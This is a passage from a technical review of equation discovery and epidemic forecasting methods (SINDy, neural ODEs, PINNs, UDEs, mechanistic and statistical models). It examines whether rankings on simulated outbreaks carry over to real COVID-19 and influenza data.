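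The weak form can remove real changes along with noise. Fung describes it as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. A two-week window would smooth out much of the noise in daily case counts, but it would also blur the effect of a lockdown that cuts transmission within a few days.

A false term may also fit the noise in one data set. To address this, the modeller fits an ensemble of models to random subsets of the data, counts how often each term appears and drops the rare ones. A third approach is to estimate the noise-free values together with the equation. Fung's version allows the estimated values to depart slightly from the equation, and it reliably recovered the Lorenz equations from data with up to 30% noise.

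*AutoSINDY* (Basiri and Nicholson, 2026) also automates the choice of candidate terms. Its program searches freely for formulas that fit small random samples of the data, breaks these formulas into terms, removes near-duplicates, and passes the rest to the weak form. The paper tests the program on six simulated systems with noise of up to 20% of each variable's standard deviation. A trial succeeded if the equations predicted a new trajectory almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99). The program succeeded in 89.7% of trials overall and 67.5% at the highest noise level, while no competing method succeeded in more than 45.0% overall.

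These results show that 5% noise is no longer a general barrier to finding equations. However, Fung's method assumes that every variable is measured without bias, and Prokop and Gelens note that weak-form methods still depend on observing the right variables. These methods are also sensitive to assumptions about correlated noise. Disease surveillance has both problems, since agencies do not count susceptible people and a laboratory backlog affects several days' case counts together.

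### Sparse regression on real disease records

Horrocks and Bauch (2020), in *Algorithmic discovery of dynamic models from infectious disease data*, applied SINDy to weekly reports of measles in England and Wales and of chickenpox and rubella in Ontario, from the 1940s to the 1960s. They predicted each week's values from the previous week's instead of using rates of change.

In a preliminary test on a simulated SIR epidemic, SINDy recovered the model when the noise was tiny, but with noise of 20 people per million it added false terms, such as one in $I^2$. The simulation's parameters imply that about 540 people per million were infected on average, so this noise was only about 4% of a typical value. SINDy still gave the largest coefficient to the correct term, seasonal transmission between susceptible and infected people.

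The real records contained only new cases, so Horrocks and Bauch had to construct the other variables. They smoothed the data, converted new cases into the number of people currently infected, and reconstructed the number of susceptible people from births, cases and an assumed starting value. They tried many starting values and many thresholds for dropping terms, and chose the combination that best balanced fit and simplicity.

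For measles, SINDy found a model with the correct two-year cycle, but it dropped only a quarter of the candidate terms. The chickenpox model had the correct annual cycle, but its largest term was a seasonal one in $I^2$, which Horrocks and Bauch interpret as probable overfitting. For rubella, SINDy produced an annual cycle instead of the large outbreaks in the data, which were several years apart. Selecting the model by its match to the strength of the cycles at each frequency, rather than to the weekly numbers, gave a much better result.

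Horrocks and Bauch also tested the measles model on a later period. After 1967, vaccination and a falling birth rate cut the supply of new susceptible children by almost half, and the regular two-year epidemics gave way to an irregular annual pattern. When they reduced the corresponding coefficient in the model from 0.606 to 0.317, its simulations changed in the same way. A model that had only memorised the earlier record would be unlikely to do this. But Horrocks and Bauch set the size of the drop themselves and compared only general patterns, so the test shows little about how accurately the model would forecast weekly cases. They had also included seasonal transmission among the candidate terms, and they warn that reconstructing the susceptible numbers may favour certain terms.

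Other researchers try to do without a reconstructed series. *Exploring Memory Effects* (2026) applies sparse regression to a tick-borne disease in Dalian, China. Its model uses delays to relate new cases to earlier ones, so the modeller doesn't have to describe the ticks' life stages. *Hybrid SINDy-EnKF in Learning Chikungunya Dynamics from Incomplete, Noisy or Partially Observed Data* (2026) combines sparse regression with an ensemble Kalman filter, which runs many simulations in parallel and corrects them as measurements arrive. Its model of this mosquito-borne disease has ten compartments.

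The basic method gives every term a constant coefficient, so it needs further modification to handle changing conditions. In *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*, Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi (2026) first use the whole series to choose the terms, then refit the most influential ones in short windows so that their coefficients can change. Forecasting requires future values of these coefficients, which a separate machine-learning model predicts from the weather.

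Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, including an SIR epidemic with a changing transmission rate, and on two real ones, greenhouse gases above oil sands ponds and cyanobacteria in lakes. Its average error was below 6% for forecasts of up to a month, and it beat two purely data-driven methods on most of the data sets. Weather plausibly drives the gases and bacteria, and meteorologists forecast it every day. The method may do less well on epidemics because there is no comparable forecast of how people will behave.

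### Neural ODEs, PINNs and UDEs

A neural ODE can forecast badly even when trained on perfect data. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two versions on the first 20% of a simulated SIR epidemic and had them forecast the other 80%. They supplied all three variables and forced the population shares to stay positive and sum to 1. Both versions fitted the training data almost exactly, but their forecasts were badly wrong.

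The likely reason is that the early part of an epidemic covers only a small range of conditions. The network learns how infections change while most people are susceptible, but its training data doesn't show how they change when few are. Prokop and Gelens found a similar limit with a simpler network, which predicted each state of the Oregonator from the one before. It reproduced the cycles under familiar conditions but failed from new starting points. It also stopped reproducing the cycles when they made the network smaller or changed its activation function.

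Su and colleagues next trained the network to run forwards and backwards over short stretches of time, which should make its internal state more consistent. The forecasts were still inaccurate. Running the model backwards over the same infection numbers adds no information about hidden variables or what will happen later.

Adding the epidemic's equations to the loss, as in a PINN, worked much better. On data from an SIR model, the forecasts were accurate even when the network received only the number infected. On data from an SIRS model, they were accurate when the network received all three variables, but when it received only the number infected, it got both the hidden variables and the long-range forecasts wrong.

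In an SIR epidemic, nobody becomes susceptible again, so past infections largely determine how many susceptible people remain. In an SIRS epidemic, people become susceptible again at an unknown rate, and this has little effect on infections until enough immunity has worn off. Many combinations of hidden values and rates can therefore fit the early SIRS data, which would explain the difference between the SIR and SIRS results. The PINN had the correct form of equation in all these tests, so hidden variables alone caused the failure, not misspecification or noise.

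Su and colleagues' last demonstration used a universal differential equation (UDE) that kept the SIRS equations and learned the rates of transmission, recovery and immunity loss with neural networks. It accurately forecast simulated SIRS epidemics from the number infected, but failed to follow the trend in real US records of influenza-like illness, which contain several waves. They attribute this failure to influences such as the seasons and waning immunity, whose effects cannot be separated using infection numbers alone.

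That explanation is plausible, but the real series differed from the simulated one in many ways. It had noise, reporting effects and changing rates, and other viruses also cause influenza-like illness. Su and colleagues present all these failures as plotted examples, without reporting error values, to motivate their own method. Some of the models might have worked with different settings.

The EpiNode method splits the infection record into a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder. Neural ODEs use these three signals to set the rates in an SIRS model, within limits chosen for the disease. For the forecast period, EpiNode extends the trend as a straight line and repeats the last seasonal cycle. It had the lowest error on every data set in its developers' own benchmark, but it did not always find the right rates when it forecast well. In simulations with changing rates, it matched the direction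 of change 66.7% of the time for the transmission rate, 50.6% for the recovery rate and 41.3% for the rate of immunity loss. Random guessing would give about 50%.

EpiNode also assumes that nobody is immune at the start, which is unrealistic for influenza. This assumption overestimates the number of susceptible people, but a transmission rate that is too low can offset the error without making the forecast worse, as with epidemics A and B, which had the same reported cases.

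### Why long series are hard to fit

Some of these models fail because training never finds good parameter values, even if such values exist. A simple oscillation shows why the length of the series matters. Suppose the data follow $\sin t$ and the model is $\sin \omega t$, with only the frequency $\omega$ to estimate. Over a long period $T$, the average squared error is approximately

$$1 - \frac{\sin(\delta T)}{\delta T}, \qquad \delta = \omega - 1$$

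The error is zero at the correct frequency, $\delta = 0$, and rises on both sides until $\delta T$ is about 4.5, then falls and rises again many times. An optimiser that always moves downhill will get stuck in a local minimum if it starts too far from the correct frequency. It can start up to about 36% away with two cycles of data, but only about 7% away with ten. More cycles would allow a more precise estimate of the frequency, but they require a closer starting guess.

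Long simulations also cause numerical problems in training, which relies on calculating how much a small change in each parameter changes the error. Over a long time span, these values can become extremely large or shrink to almost zero.

The usual remedy is to fit the model to short stretches first. Curriculum learning trains it on the beginning of the series and gradually adds the rest. Multiple shooting cuts the series into windows with their own starting values, much as Hartig and Dormann did for the logistic map, and penalises jumps in the model's trajectory where the windows meet. Persson and colleagues combined the two in curriculum multiple shooting, which starts with short windows and merges them in stages until one window covers the whole series.

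They compared their method with four others on four problems. Two used the same simulated Lotka–Volterra data with 5% noise, once with a UDE and once with a neural ODE. The models trained on roughly one population cycle and forecast the next. The other two problems used UDEs on real data: 79 days of infected and recovered people from the United Kingdom's first COVID-19 outbreak, and a recording of a double pendulum. The researchers ran every method from 100 random starting points. The table gives the median squared error inside the training window, followed by the error beyond it:

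| Training method | Lotka–Volterra UDE, simulated | Lotka–Volterra neural ODE, simulated | COVID-19 UDE, real | Pendulum UDE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum multiple shooting | 0.010 / 0.015 | 0.0091 / 0.0126 | 0.0113 / 0.0606 | 0.27 / 2.45 |
| Curriculum learning | 0.012 / 0.079 | 0.0084 / 0.0126 | 0.0111 / 0.0605 | 0.27 / 6.07 |
| Multiple shooting | 0.010 / 0.025 | 0.0084 / 0.0128 | 13.3 / 24.9 | 3.19 / 17.6 |
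| Adam (a standard optimiser) | 0.024 / 0.188 | 0.0103 / 0.0157 | 0.0142 / 0.0839 | 0.47 / 2.99 |
| Adam, then BFGS (a more powerful optimiser) | 0.005 / 1.52 | 0.0057 / 0.0180 | 0.0115 / 0.0759 | 0.18 / 15.7 |

Multiple shooting had the second-lowest forecast error for the simulated UDE but the highest on both real data sets. Someone who had chosen among the established methods by their results on the simulated UDE would have picked the worst one for the COVID-19 outbreak. The COVID-19 errors are squared differences between logarithms, so an error of 0.0606 means the forecasts were typically off by about 28%, while 24.9 means they were off by a factor of about 150.

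Hidden variables may have contributed to multiple shooting's failure on the COVID-19 data, which did not include the susceptible or quarantined populations. Multiple shooting has to estimate their starting values in every window. But it also came last on the pendulum data, which included every variable. Persson and colleagues suspect the penalty on gaps between windows, which is hard to tune. The four problems also involve different equations, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether using real data caused the change in ranking. Even on the same simulated data, curriculum learning came third with the UDE but tied for first with the neural ODE.

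A close fit was again a poor predictor of forecast accuracy. Adding BFGS gave the lowest error inside the training window on three of the four problems but the highest forecast error on both simulated ones, because the models had fitted the noise. Curriculum multiple shooting had the lowest forecast error, or practically tied for it, on all four problems, although its lead over Adam on the pendulum could be due to chance.

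Comparing the estimated rates with the true ones in the simulated data also revealed a fault that was not visible in the forecasts. The true birth rate of the prey was 1.3 and the true death rate of the predators was 1.8. Curriculum multiple shooting gave median estimates of 1.0 and 1.45. Multiple shooting pushed both estimates towards zero, so the neural network had replaced the known part of the equations, even though the method's forecasts ranked second. The true rates for the real outbreak are unknown, so the same check is not possible there.

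Software also affected the results. When the researchers repeated the comparison in another programming language with the same settings, the forecast error of the neural ODE trained with Adam rose from 0.016 to 0.062, while that of the Lotka–Volterra UDE trained with Adam fell from 0.188 to 0.053. Errors with their own method changed little.

Mechanistic models have the same training problem. Persson and colleagues fitted eight of them to real data, mostly from cell biology, starting from 1,000 random sets of parameter values. Curriculum multiple shooting found the best fit between 1.3 and 40 times as often as ordinary fitting, depending on the model. Curriculum learning did even better on three of the eight. The test measured only how reliably each method found the best fit, which may still forecast badly if the equations are wrong.

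### Mechanistic models with fixed rates

A mechanistic model is less affected by noise than most neural models because it has few parameters to fit. But these parameters are usually constant, so its forecasts can go wrong when conditions change. Suppose $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ per day early in an SIR epidemic, so that infections double every 3.5 days. If people then halve their contacts, $\beta$ falls to 0.2 and infections level off. A model that keeps the old rate will predict about 16 times too many infections two weeks later.

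Refitting the model to the whole series can replace this error with a less obvious one. With a constant transmission rate, an SIR model can reproduce the levelling-off only through a shortage of susceptible people. At $\beta = 0.4$, infections stop growing when the susceptible share reaches $\gamma/\beta$, or 50%. If the reporting fraction is unknown, the model can therefore fit the data with half the population immune, and it will forecast a decline. In reality almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections will grow again as soon as people resume their contacts.

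The main fix is to let the rates change over time. Su and colleagues point out that this adds many unknowns. Three rates that change every week for three years require nearly 470 numbers instead of three. Modellers therefore usually assume that a rate changes smoothly or follows a simple formula, like the one Mohammed and colleagues used for Spain. A forecast also needs the future transmission rate. The simplest choice is to keep the latest estimate, which works until behaviour changes again.

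### Statistical forecasters

An autoregressive model forecasts from the latest observations and doesn't use a transmission rate, so it adapts quickly to a change even though it doesn't represent the cause. For example, if weekly cases are 100, 200, 400, 400 and 400, a model that assumes next week's growth rate will equal last week's predicts 800 after the first 400, twice the true number. One week later, the latest growth rate is zero, so the model correctly predicts 400.

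The same forecaster would miss every peak, because it projects continued growth until the data show otherwise. An SIR model can predict a peak in advance if susceptible people really are running out and its estimates of the rates and the immune share are good. Short-range forecasts benefit from the similarity between neighbouring weeks, but this benefit shrinks as the horizon grows.

Adapting quickly is also a weakness when a change in the data comes from reporting. Delayed cases from England inflated the United Kingdom's published counts for 3 and 4 October 2020. A forecaster that extended the apparent growth would have predicted about 41,000 cases for 5 October, roughly four times the underlying level. Giving less weight to the latest value would have reduced the error, but it would also delay the response to a real surge. An observation model can separate delayed cases from a real surge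 if the modeller knows about the delay.

A statistical forecaster uses only the recorded series, so it can still forecast when some variables are hidden. For the same reason, it cannot estimate $R_0$ or the number of people infected, or predict the effect of a vaccination programme that has no precedent in the data.

The table summarises the main weakness of each family and the repairs for it:

| Family | What clean synthetic tests hide | Available repair |
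|---|---|---|
| Sparse regression | Noise in the rates of change and candidate terms; failure when a variable or term is missing | Weak form, ensembles or joint estimation of noise-free values; reconstructed variables or delays |
| Neural ODE | Wrong forecasts for conditions absent from the training data | Data from more varied conditions; known terms in the equation; training in stages |
| PINN | Hidden variables and rates that the equations constrain too weakly | Measurements of more variables; known values or narrow limits for some rates |
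| UDE | Outside influences that the data cannot separate; a network that replaces the known terms | Trend and seasonal inputs; a penalty on the network's output; training in stages |
| Mechanistic model | Large errors when supposedly constant rates change | Rates that change over time; frequent refitting |
| Statistical forecaster | Missed turning points; overreaction to reporting errors | Smoothing; correction for late reports; combination with a mechanistic model |

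## The same epidemic models ranked on simulated and real outbreaks

Every model family has weaknesses that real data can expose, so a ranking from synthetic data could easily change on real data. Testing this requires scoring the same models on both kinds, as Rama and colleagues did with a PINN and a conventional mechanistic model. They note that earlier studies had mostly tested epidemic PINNs either alone or against other neural networks or simplified baselines.

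### One set of equations, two ways to fit it

Both models use the same extended SEIR equations, with 16 age groups and extra compartments for people who have died and for deaths that officials have recorded. For the susceptible share $s_a$ of age group $a$, the equation is

$$\frac{ds_a}{dt} = -\beta\, s_a \sum_{a'=1}^{16} C_{aa'}\, i_{a'}$$

Here $i_{a'}$ is the infectious share of group $a'$, and $C_{aa'}$ is the number of contacts that a person in group $a$ has with people in group $a'$. An infected person spends an average of 3.7 days in the exposed compartment and 2.5 days in the infectious one. Rama and colleagues took these durations, the contact numbers and the risk of death at each age from earlier research. They then had to estimate only the start of the epidemic, the average delay before officials record a death, and $R_0$. The transmission rate is constant, and neither model received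 information about lockdowns or travel.

The PINN takes time, $R_0$ and the average delay as inputs and outputs the shares of people in all 96 compartments. Rama and colleagues trained it once, on solutions of the equations for 1,089 combinations of $R_0$ and delay, and then kept its weights fixed. It therefore serves as a fast substitute for a solver. To fit an outbreak, an MCMC program searches for the values of $R_0$, delay and starting time that bring the network's curve closest to the data.

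The mechanistic model uses the same equations but draws at random how many people move between compartments in each time step. Its fitting method, approximate Bayesian computation, simulates epidemics with many parameter values and keeps the values whose simulations resemble the data closely enough. It then repeats the search near those values with a stricter threshold each time, for ten rounds in all.

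Rama and colleagues refitted both models every week and forecast the next four weeks. The latest week counted twice as much in the fit as the week before it and three times as much as the week before that. The baseline forecasts that the last observed value will continue. Its intervals come from past week-to-week changes, each counted once as a rise and once as a fall so that the intervals favour neither growth nor decline.

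The table gives the main results for all four horizons together. The errors are relative to the baseline's.

| | Simulated, $R_0 = 1.5$ | Simulated, $R_0 = 2.0$ | London deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, PINN | 0.23 | 0.13 | 2.53 |
| MAE, mechanistic | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3.58 |
| WIS, PINN | 0.22 | 0.13 | 2.63 |
| WIS, mechanistic | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3.88 |
| Coverage of 50% and 90% intervals, PINN | 34%, 55% | 21%, 32% | 8%, 39% |
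| Coverage of 50% and 90% intervals, mechanistic | 81%, 100% | 96%, 100% | 18%, 44% |
| Coverage of 50% and 90% intervals, baseline | 33%, 58% | 41%, 59% | 62%, 79% |

### Results on the simulated waves

The simulated waves came from the shared equations, with an $R_0$ of 1.5 over 34 weeks or 2.0 over 24 weeks. The models received weekly new infections with negative binomial noise ($r = 100$). These data included no deaths or reporting delays.

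Both models' errors were 72–91% lower than the baseline's, depending on the wave and the score. The mechanistic model's errors were 14–22% lower than the PINN's in the slower wave and 25–28% lower in the faster one. Its advantage was largest for forecasts one week ahead. For forecasts four weeks ahead in the slower wave, the PINN had a slightly lower WIS (0.128 versus 0.137).

The PINN's intervals were much too narrow, while the mechanistic model's were too wide. Rama and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the mechanistic model's intervals covering chance in the spread of the disease as well as uncertainty about the parameters. The PINN's cover only parameter uncertainty, which becomes small once the data determine $R_0$ well. The PINN's fitting method may have narrowed its intervals further by assuming Poisson noise, which is far smaller than the noise in the simulated counts.

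The PINN forecast less accurately than the mechanistic model but estimated $R_0$ slightly better. After both models were fitted to the whole series, the PINN's median estimates were off by 0.1% and 1.1% in the two waves, compared with 1.0% and 2.0% for the mechanistic model. In the faster wave, however, the PINN's 90% interval for $R_0$ just missed the true value. Even on simulated data, then, which model seemed better could depend on whether someone wanted forecasts or an estimate of $R_0$.

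The simulated test was an inverse crime for both models, since both used the generator's equations, but the mechanistic model also started its epidemics the way the generator did. Each simulated wave began with 1,000 infected people, spread across the age groups in proportion to their size and divided between the exposed and infectious compartments by a fixed rule. The mechanistic model used the same rule and had to estimate only the number of people. The PINN was trained on epidemics that began with one infectious person in each age group, so it had to approximate the simulated start by shifting its curve in time. This may have given the mechanistic model an advantage in the early forecasts, when there were few data to correct a poor start. The size of this advantage is unknown, but it can't have mattered much for the full series, where the PINN's estimates of $R_0$ were closer.

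Rama and colleagues repeated the simulated test with more noise ($r = 50$). The mechanistic model still ranked above the PINN, with a relative WIS of 0.27 versus 0.35 in the slower wave and 0.16 versus 0.21 in the faster one. Extra noise of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain why the ranking changed in London.

### Results on London's first wave

The real series contains weekly COVID-19 deaths in London from mid-February to mid-July 2020. Rama and colleagues made their first forecast with data up to the week of 15 March. They scored 18 forecasts one week ahead but only 15 four weeks ahead, because later four-week forecasts would have run past the end of the series. Across all four horizons, from one to four weeks, they scored 66 forecasts per model.

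The PINN had the lower errors this time, by 29–41% depending on the score. The two models were close one week ahead, where the mechanistic model had a slightly lower MAE and the PINN had a slightly lower WIS. By four weeks ahead the gap had widened, with a relative WIS of 3.25 for the PINN and 5.02 for the mechanistic model.

Most of the PINN's advantage came from the weeks before and around the peak, when both models predicted far too many deaths. Their forecasts were about twice the recorded number one week ahead and about four to seven times that number three and four weeks ahead. The PINN's forecasts were lower, and so closer to the recorded deaths. After the peak, the mechanistic model's central forecasts were closer, because the PINN predicted too slow a decline. But the numbers were larger around the peak, so errors there weigh more in an average.

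Coverage shows the same failure. The 90% intervals contained 29 of the 66 outcomes for the mechanistic model and 26 for the PINN, so the mechanistic model led by only three forecasts. The intervals were fairly wide in the early weeks but centered on the wrong values.

The constant transmission rate probably explains much of the overshoot, because it lets an epidemic slow down only when susceptible people run short. Rama and colleagues allowed values of $R_0$ between 1.3 and 3. In a well-mixed population, the share $z$ of people who are infected by the end of an epidemic satisfies

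$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

For $R_0 = 1.3$, the solution is about 42%. Age groups change this figure somewhat, but even the mildest epidemic the models allowed would have infected a large part of London. The models also fixed the risk of death at each age, so many infections meant many deaths. In reality, people cut their contacts in March, long before immunity could have stopped the disease.

The estimates from the last forecasting date fit this explanation. Both models put $R_0$ at about 1.64 and the effective reproduction number at about 0.74. Rama and colleagues calculated the effective number as $R_0$ times the susceptible share, so the susceptible share must have been $0.74/1.64$, or 45%. In both models, then, the wave ended because more than half of Londoners had caught the virus. The near-perfect agreement between the models offers little reassurance, because they shared a wrong assumption.

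### Why losing to the baseline matters more

For anyone choosing a forecast, the comparison with the baseline matters more than the change in order. On London's deaths, the PINN's average error was 29% lower than the mechanistic model's, but the baseline, which repeats last week's figure, had an average error 61% lower than the PINN's. Across all the error scores, the PINN's errors were about 2.5 to 2.9 times the baseline's, and the mechanistic model's were 3.6 to 5.0 times the baseline's.

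The simulated results did not show this. Relative WIS was about 12 times higher in London than on the slower simulated wave for the PINN, and 20 times higher for the mechanistic model. The two models differed much less from each other, with the higher WIS at most 1.5 times the lower in any of the three tests. Relying on the simulated results would have caused a small error in choosing between the models and a much larger one in deciding whether to use either.

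Part of the increase in the relative scores comes from the baseline, which repeats the last observed value. This is a poor forecast in a fast simulated wave, where weekly infections change a lot within a month. Deaths follow infections with varying delays, which smooths the series and makes the last value harder to beat. The relative scores therefore exaggerate how much worse the models' own forecasts became. They are still useful for judging whether a model would have improved on last week's figure, which was freely available in London.

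The result shows that modellers cannot learn from a simulated test with a constant transmission rate that assuming a constant rate is a mistake. It does not rule out either family of models. Rama and colleagues kept the models simple to compare them on equal terms, and a team forecasting a real epidemic would let the transmission rate change.

### What could have reversed the order

Rama and colleagues suggest that the neural network may have given the PINN some flexibility to follow an epidemic that departs from the equations, while the mechanistic model was more tightly bound to them. They offer this only as a possible explanation, because they tested a single real wave. It would match the general pattern that the more flexible model does better when the equations are misspecified.

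A weakness of this explanation is that this PINN was trained only on solutions of the equations, and its weights were not adjusted to London's deaths. Fitting it to London changed only $R_0$, the delay and the starting time, so it could not depart from the equations to match the data as an ordinary PINN can. Any departures were approximation errors left over from training, and there is no reason to expect these to improve the fit to London.

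The models also handled reporting delays differently. Suppose 100 people die on the same day and the average delay is 21 days. In the mechanistic model, officials record all 100 deaths exactly 21 days later. In the PINN's equations, they record a constant fraction of the outstanding deaths per day, so 28 deaths appear within a week and 14 are still missing after six weeks. Spreading the reports out lowers the peak and lengthens the decline. The PINN's forecasts for London were indeed lower than the mechanistic model's around the peak and fell more slowly afterwards. The simulated test had no deaths to report, so this difference could not have affected the ranking there.

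The fitting methods may have contributed as well. The PINN was fitted with a Poisson likelihood, and Rama and colleagues ran it 100 times for each forecasting date and kept the run that best fitted the past weeks. The mechanistic model's fitting method minimised a percentage error instead. Rama and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions of the equations are not strictly identical and describe their study as a comparison of two specific implementations. Replacing the neural network with an ordinary solver, while keeping the same delay rule and MCMC fit, would help to separate these causes. If the solver version forecast London's deaths equally well, the network could not be the reason for the PINN's lead.

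Rama and colleagues checked how much the results depend on the choice of past data. When they fitted the models to only the last five weeks and weighted those weeks equally, the PINN's errors fell by 5–16% and the coverage of its 90% intervals rose from 39% to 62%. The mechanistic model's errors hardly changed, and its coverage fell from 44% to 36%. The PINN therefore remained more accurate than the mechanistic model and now had better coverage too, but its errors were still more than twice the baseline's. Because the window and the weights changed together, the check doesn't show which change helped.

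These results come from one wave in one city. The 66 forecasts overlap heavily, and a few weeks around the peak account for much of the error. The models might have ranked differently in a first wave with an earlier lockdown or a slower rise. The failure to beat the baseline is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it has a plausible cause that would apply wherever people change their behaviour during an outbreak.

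### Eight methods on simulated epidemics and influenza

Su and colleagues tested more than two methods, so their rankings can differ between simulated and real data in more ways than a reversal. Their benchmark for EpiNode, the method that splits the infection record into a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder, includes four simulated series. Two came from SIRS equations, one with constant rates and the other with rates that rise and fall periodically. A third came from SIR equations, and the fourth from SEIRS equations, which have both an exposed compartment and waning immunity. The real series is a weekly US record of influenza-like illness from mid-2022 to mid-2025.

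The benchmark table has eight competitors for EpiNode:

- ARIMA, the standard statistical forecaster.
- LSTM, a neural network with a memory for earlier values in a sequence.
- EINN-SIRS and EINN-SEIRm, two versions of a physics-informed network with different epidemic equations.
- Neural ODE, latent ODE and KAN-ODE, which learn rates of change without epidemic equations.
- EARTH, a neural ODE that can represent the spread of a disease between regions.

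Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is exactly reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

For example, ARIMA had the highest RMSE of the eight on the SIRS series with changing rates but the second-lowest on influenza. Its rank changed by 6, which adds 36 to the sum of squares. EINN-SIRS fell from first to seventh and adds another 36. The remaining six methods add 44, so the total is 116 and

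$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 116}{8 \times 63} \approx -0.38$$

The next table gives the correlation between each simulated ranking and the influenza ranking. The second column of numbers includes EpiNode. The last column instead ranks the eight competitors by the average absolute error in the height of the epidemic's peak.

| Simulated series | RMSE, eight competitors | RMSE, with EpiNode | Peak height, eight competitors |
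|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS, changing rates | −0.38 | 0.03 | −0.33 |
| SIR | −0.14 | 0.20 | −0.43 |
| SIRS, constant rates | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.64 |
| SEIRS | 0.48 | 0.63 | −0.19 |

The SIRS series with changing rates has recurring waves, as influenza does, but its RMSE ranking had the lowest correlation of the four with the influenza ranking. This may be because of EINN-SIRS and ARIMA, the two methods whose ranks changed most. EINN-SIRS contains the same SIRS equations that generated the simulated series. ARIMA overshot the peak of that series by about 1.2 times the whole population. It made no such error on influenza, and that was enough for second place. Without these two methods, the correlation among the other six would be between about 0 and 0.2.

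### How far to trust these correlations

Eight methods are too few for a firm conclusion. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight methods varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.38, and all four RMSE correlations lie within about 1.3 standard deviations of zero. They are compatible with no relationship, and also with a moderate one in either direction. The four values are also not separate tests, because each compares a simulated ranking with the same influenza ranking.

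That influenza ranking is itself uncertain. Several methods' scores lie within one standard deviation of each other across repeated runs, so another set of runs could reorder them. Six of the eight competitors also underestimated the height of the peak by similar amounts, between 0.055 and 0.063, and five had exactly the same average error in its timing, 28 weeks. Identical timing errors would be expected if the forecasts had no real peak and were simply highest at the same end of the forecast period, in which case much of the ranking only compares failed forecasts with each other.

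The peak-height correlations are all negative, but they are no more reliable. EINN-SEIRm ranks first among the competitors on influenza with an average error of −0.018, yet the standard deviation between its runs is 0.053. Some runs must have overshot the peak while others fell short, so the errors partly cancelled in the average.

Including EpiNode would raise every correlation, and the lowest would go from −0.38 to about zero, because EpiNode had the lowest RMSE on all five series. A reader could fairly object that excluding the only method that kept its rank makes the rankings look less stable than they were. It is left out because its developers tuned it separately for each data set, searching for the best number of components and other settings, but ran the competitors with default settings. Its consistent lead may therefore be due as much to tuning as to the method.

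Some models were also tested outside their intended use. Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues designed EINN to combine an epidemic model with information from different sources, but in this benchmark it received a single series of infections. EARTH received data from only one region, so it couldn't use its ability to link regions. With more suitable data, either might have ranked higher on influenza.

The influenza scores cover only one of the ten US health regions, region 4 in the Southeast. Su and colleagues separately compared EpiNode's forecasts across all ten and reported that they were accurate in regions 4 and 6 but less accurate in regions 7 and 10. They attribute the difference to more regular seasons in regions 4 and 6. It is unknown how the competing models would rank in a region with less regular seasons.

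The forecasting tasks differed too. Su and colleagues trained the models on the first 10% of the SIR series, which tests whether they can predict a whole epidemic from its start. For influenza, they trained the models on the first 70% of the record, or about two seasons, and had them forecast the third. A method that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the other, even if both series came from the same source.

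The study also tested two recent general-purpose neural forecasters, TimeKAN and TimeMixer++, that are missing from the benchmark table. Their errors on the SIR series were too large to fit on the plot. Without their influenza scores, we can't tell how including them would change the correlations.

The benchmark also lacks a naive baseline, like the one that exposed the more serious problem in London. For seasonal influenza, an obvious baseline would repeat the previous year's figures. EpiNode already does something similar with the seasonal part of its input, so this comparison would show how much the rest of the method adds. It would also show whether the competitors' forecasts were worth ranking.

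### Results from other studies

Two other comparisons, by Persson and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues, also used both simulated and real data. In both, the leading method mostly stayed ahead, and as with EpiNode, it was the researchers' own. The ranking of the established methods that Persson and colleagues tested was less stable. These studies involve different tasks, and three cases are too few to establish a pattern. A new method's lead on both kinds of data is also weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems, because its developers usually keep working on it until it does well on all their tests.

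The London study is a partial exception. Some of its researchers had developed the PINN's design, but they still reported that it lost on the simulated waves and did worse than the baseline on the real wave.

That design had already produced better results on influenza. In *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rama, Santin and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on simulated SIR epidemics and used it to forecast Italy's 2023–24 and 2024–25 influenza seasons. Its accuracy was competitive with that of the methods in Influcast, an Italian project that collects influenza forecasts from several teams, but its intervals still needed improvement. Its equations were even simpler than the London network's, with no age groups or exposed compartment, and its rates were also constant.

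The better result on influenza suggests that constant rates do less harm in some real outbreaks than in others. A typical influenza season has no lockdown, and its single wave is much more like the simulated epidemics on which the network trained. Influenza surveillance also counts illnesses, so the model did not have to work back from deaths. These results don't justify a general claim that PINNs fail on real data or that they beat mechanistic models there. The study of Italian influenza doesn't settle how the two rank either, because it didn't score the same competitors on simulated epidemics.

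A ranking can also depend on how much biological detail the models contain. *Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* (2026) measured how different additions affected the accuracy of short-term influenza forecasts. Learning from past seasons improved accuracy by 22.4%, and data on visits to emergency departments improved it by another 5.3%. More detailed biology improved it little or not at all. The visit data partly made up for biology that the model left out. A simplified version ranked among the top ensemble performers in the 2025–26 season of FluSight, the forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

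A synthetic test could easily suggest the opposite, since it favours models that share the generator's biological detail. A simulated outbreak usually has no past seasons to learn from and no emergency department data, so the test can't show the benefit of the additions that helped most with real influenza.

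## When rankings on synthetic series carry over to real ones

In the epidemic benchmark, a model's rank on simulated series poorly predicted its rank on real influenza data. Rankings carried over better in *SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *SynTSBench* tested 15 forecasting models on a wide range of artificial series and 13 of them on eight real datasets. The same three models ranked highest on both, in the same order.

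### A broad test that agreed with real data

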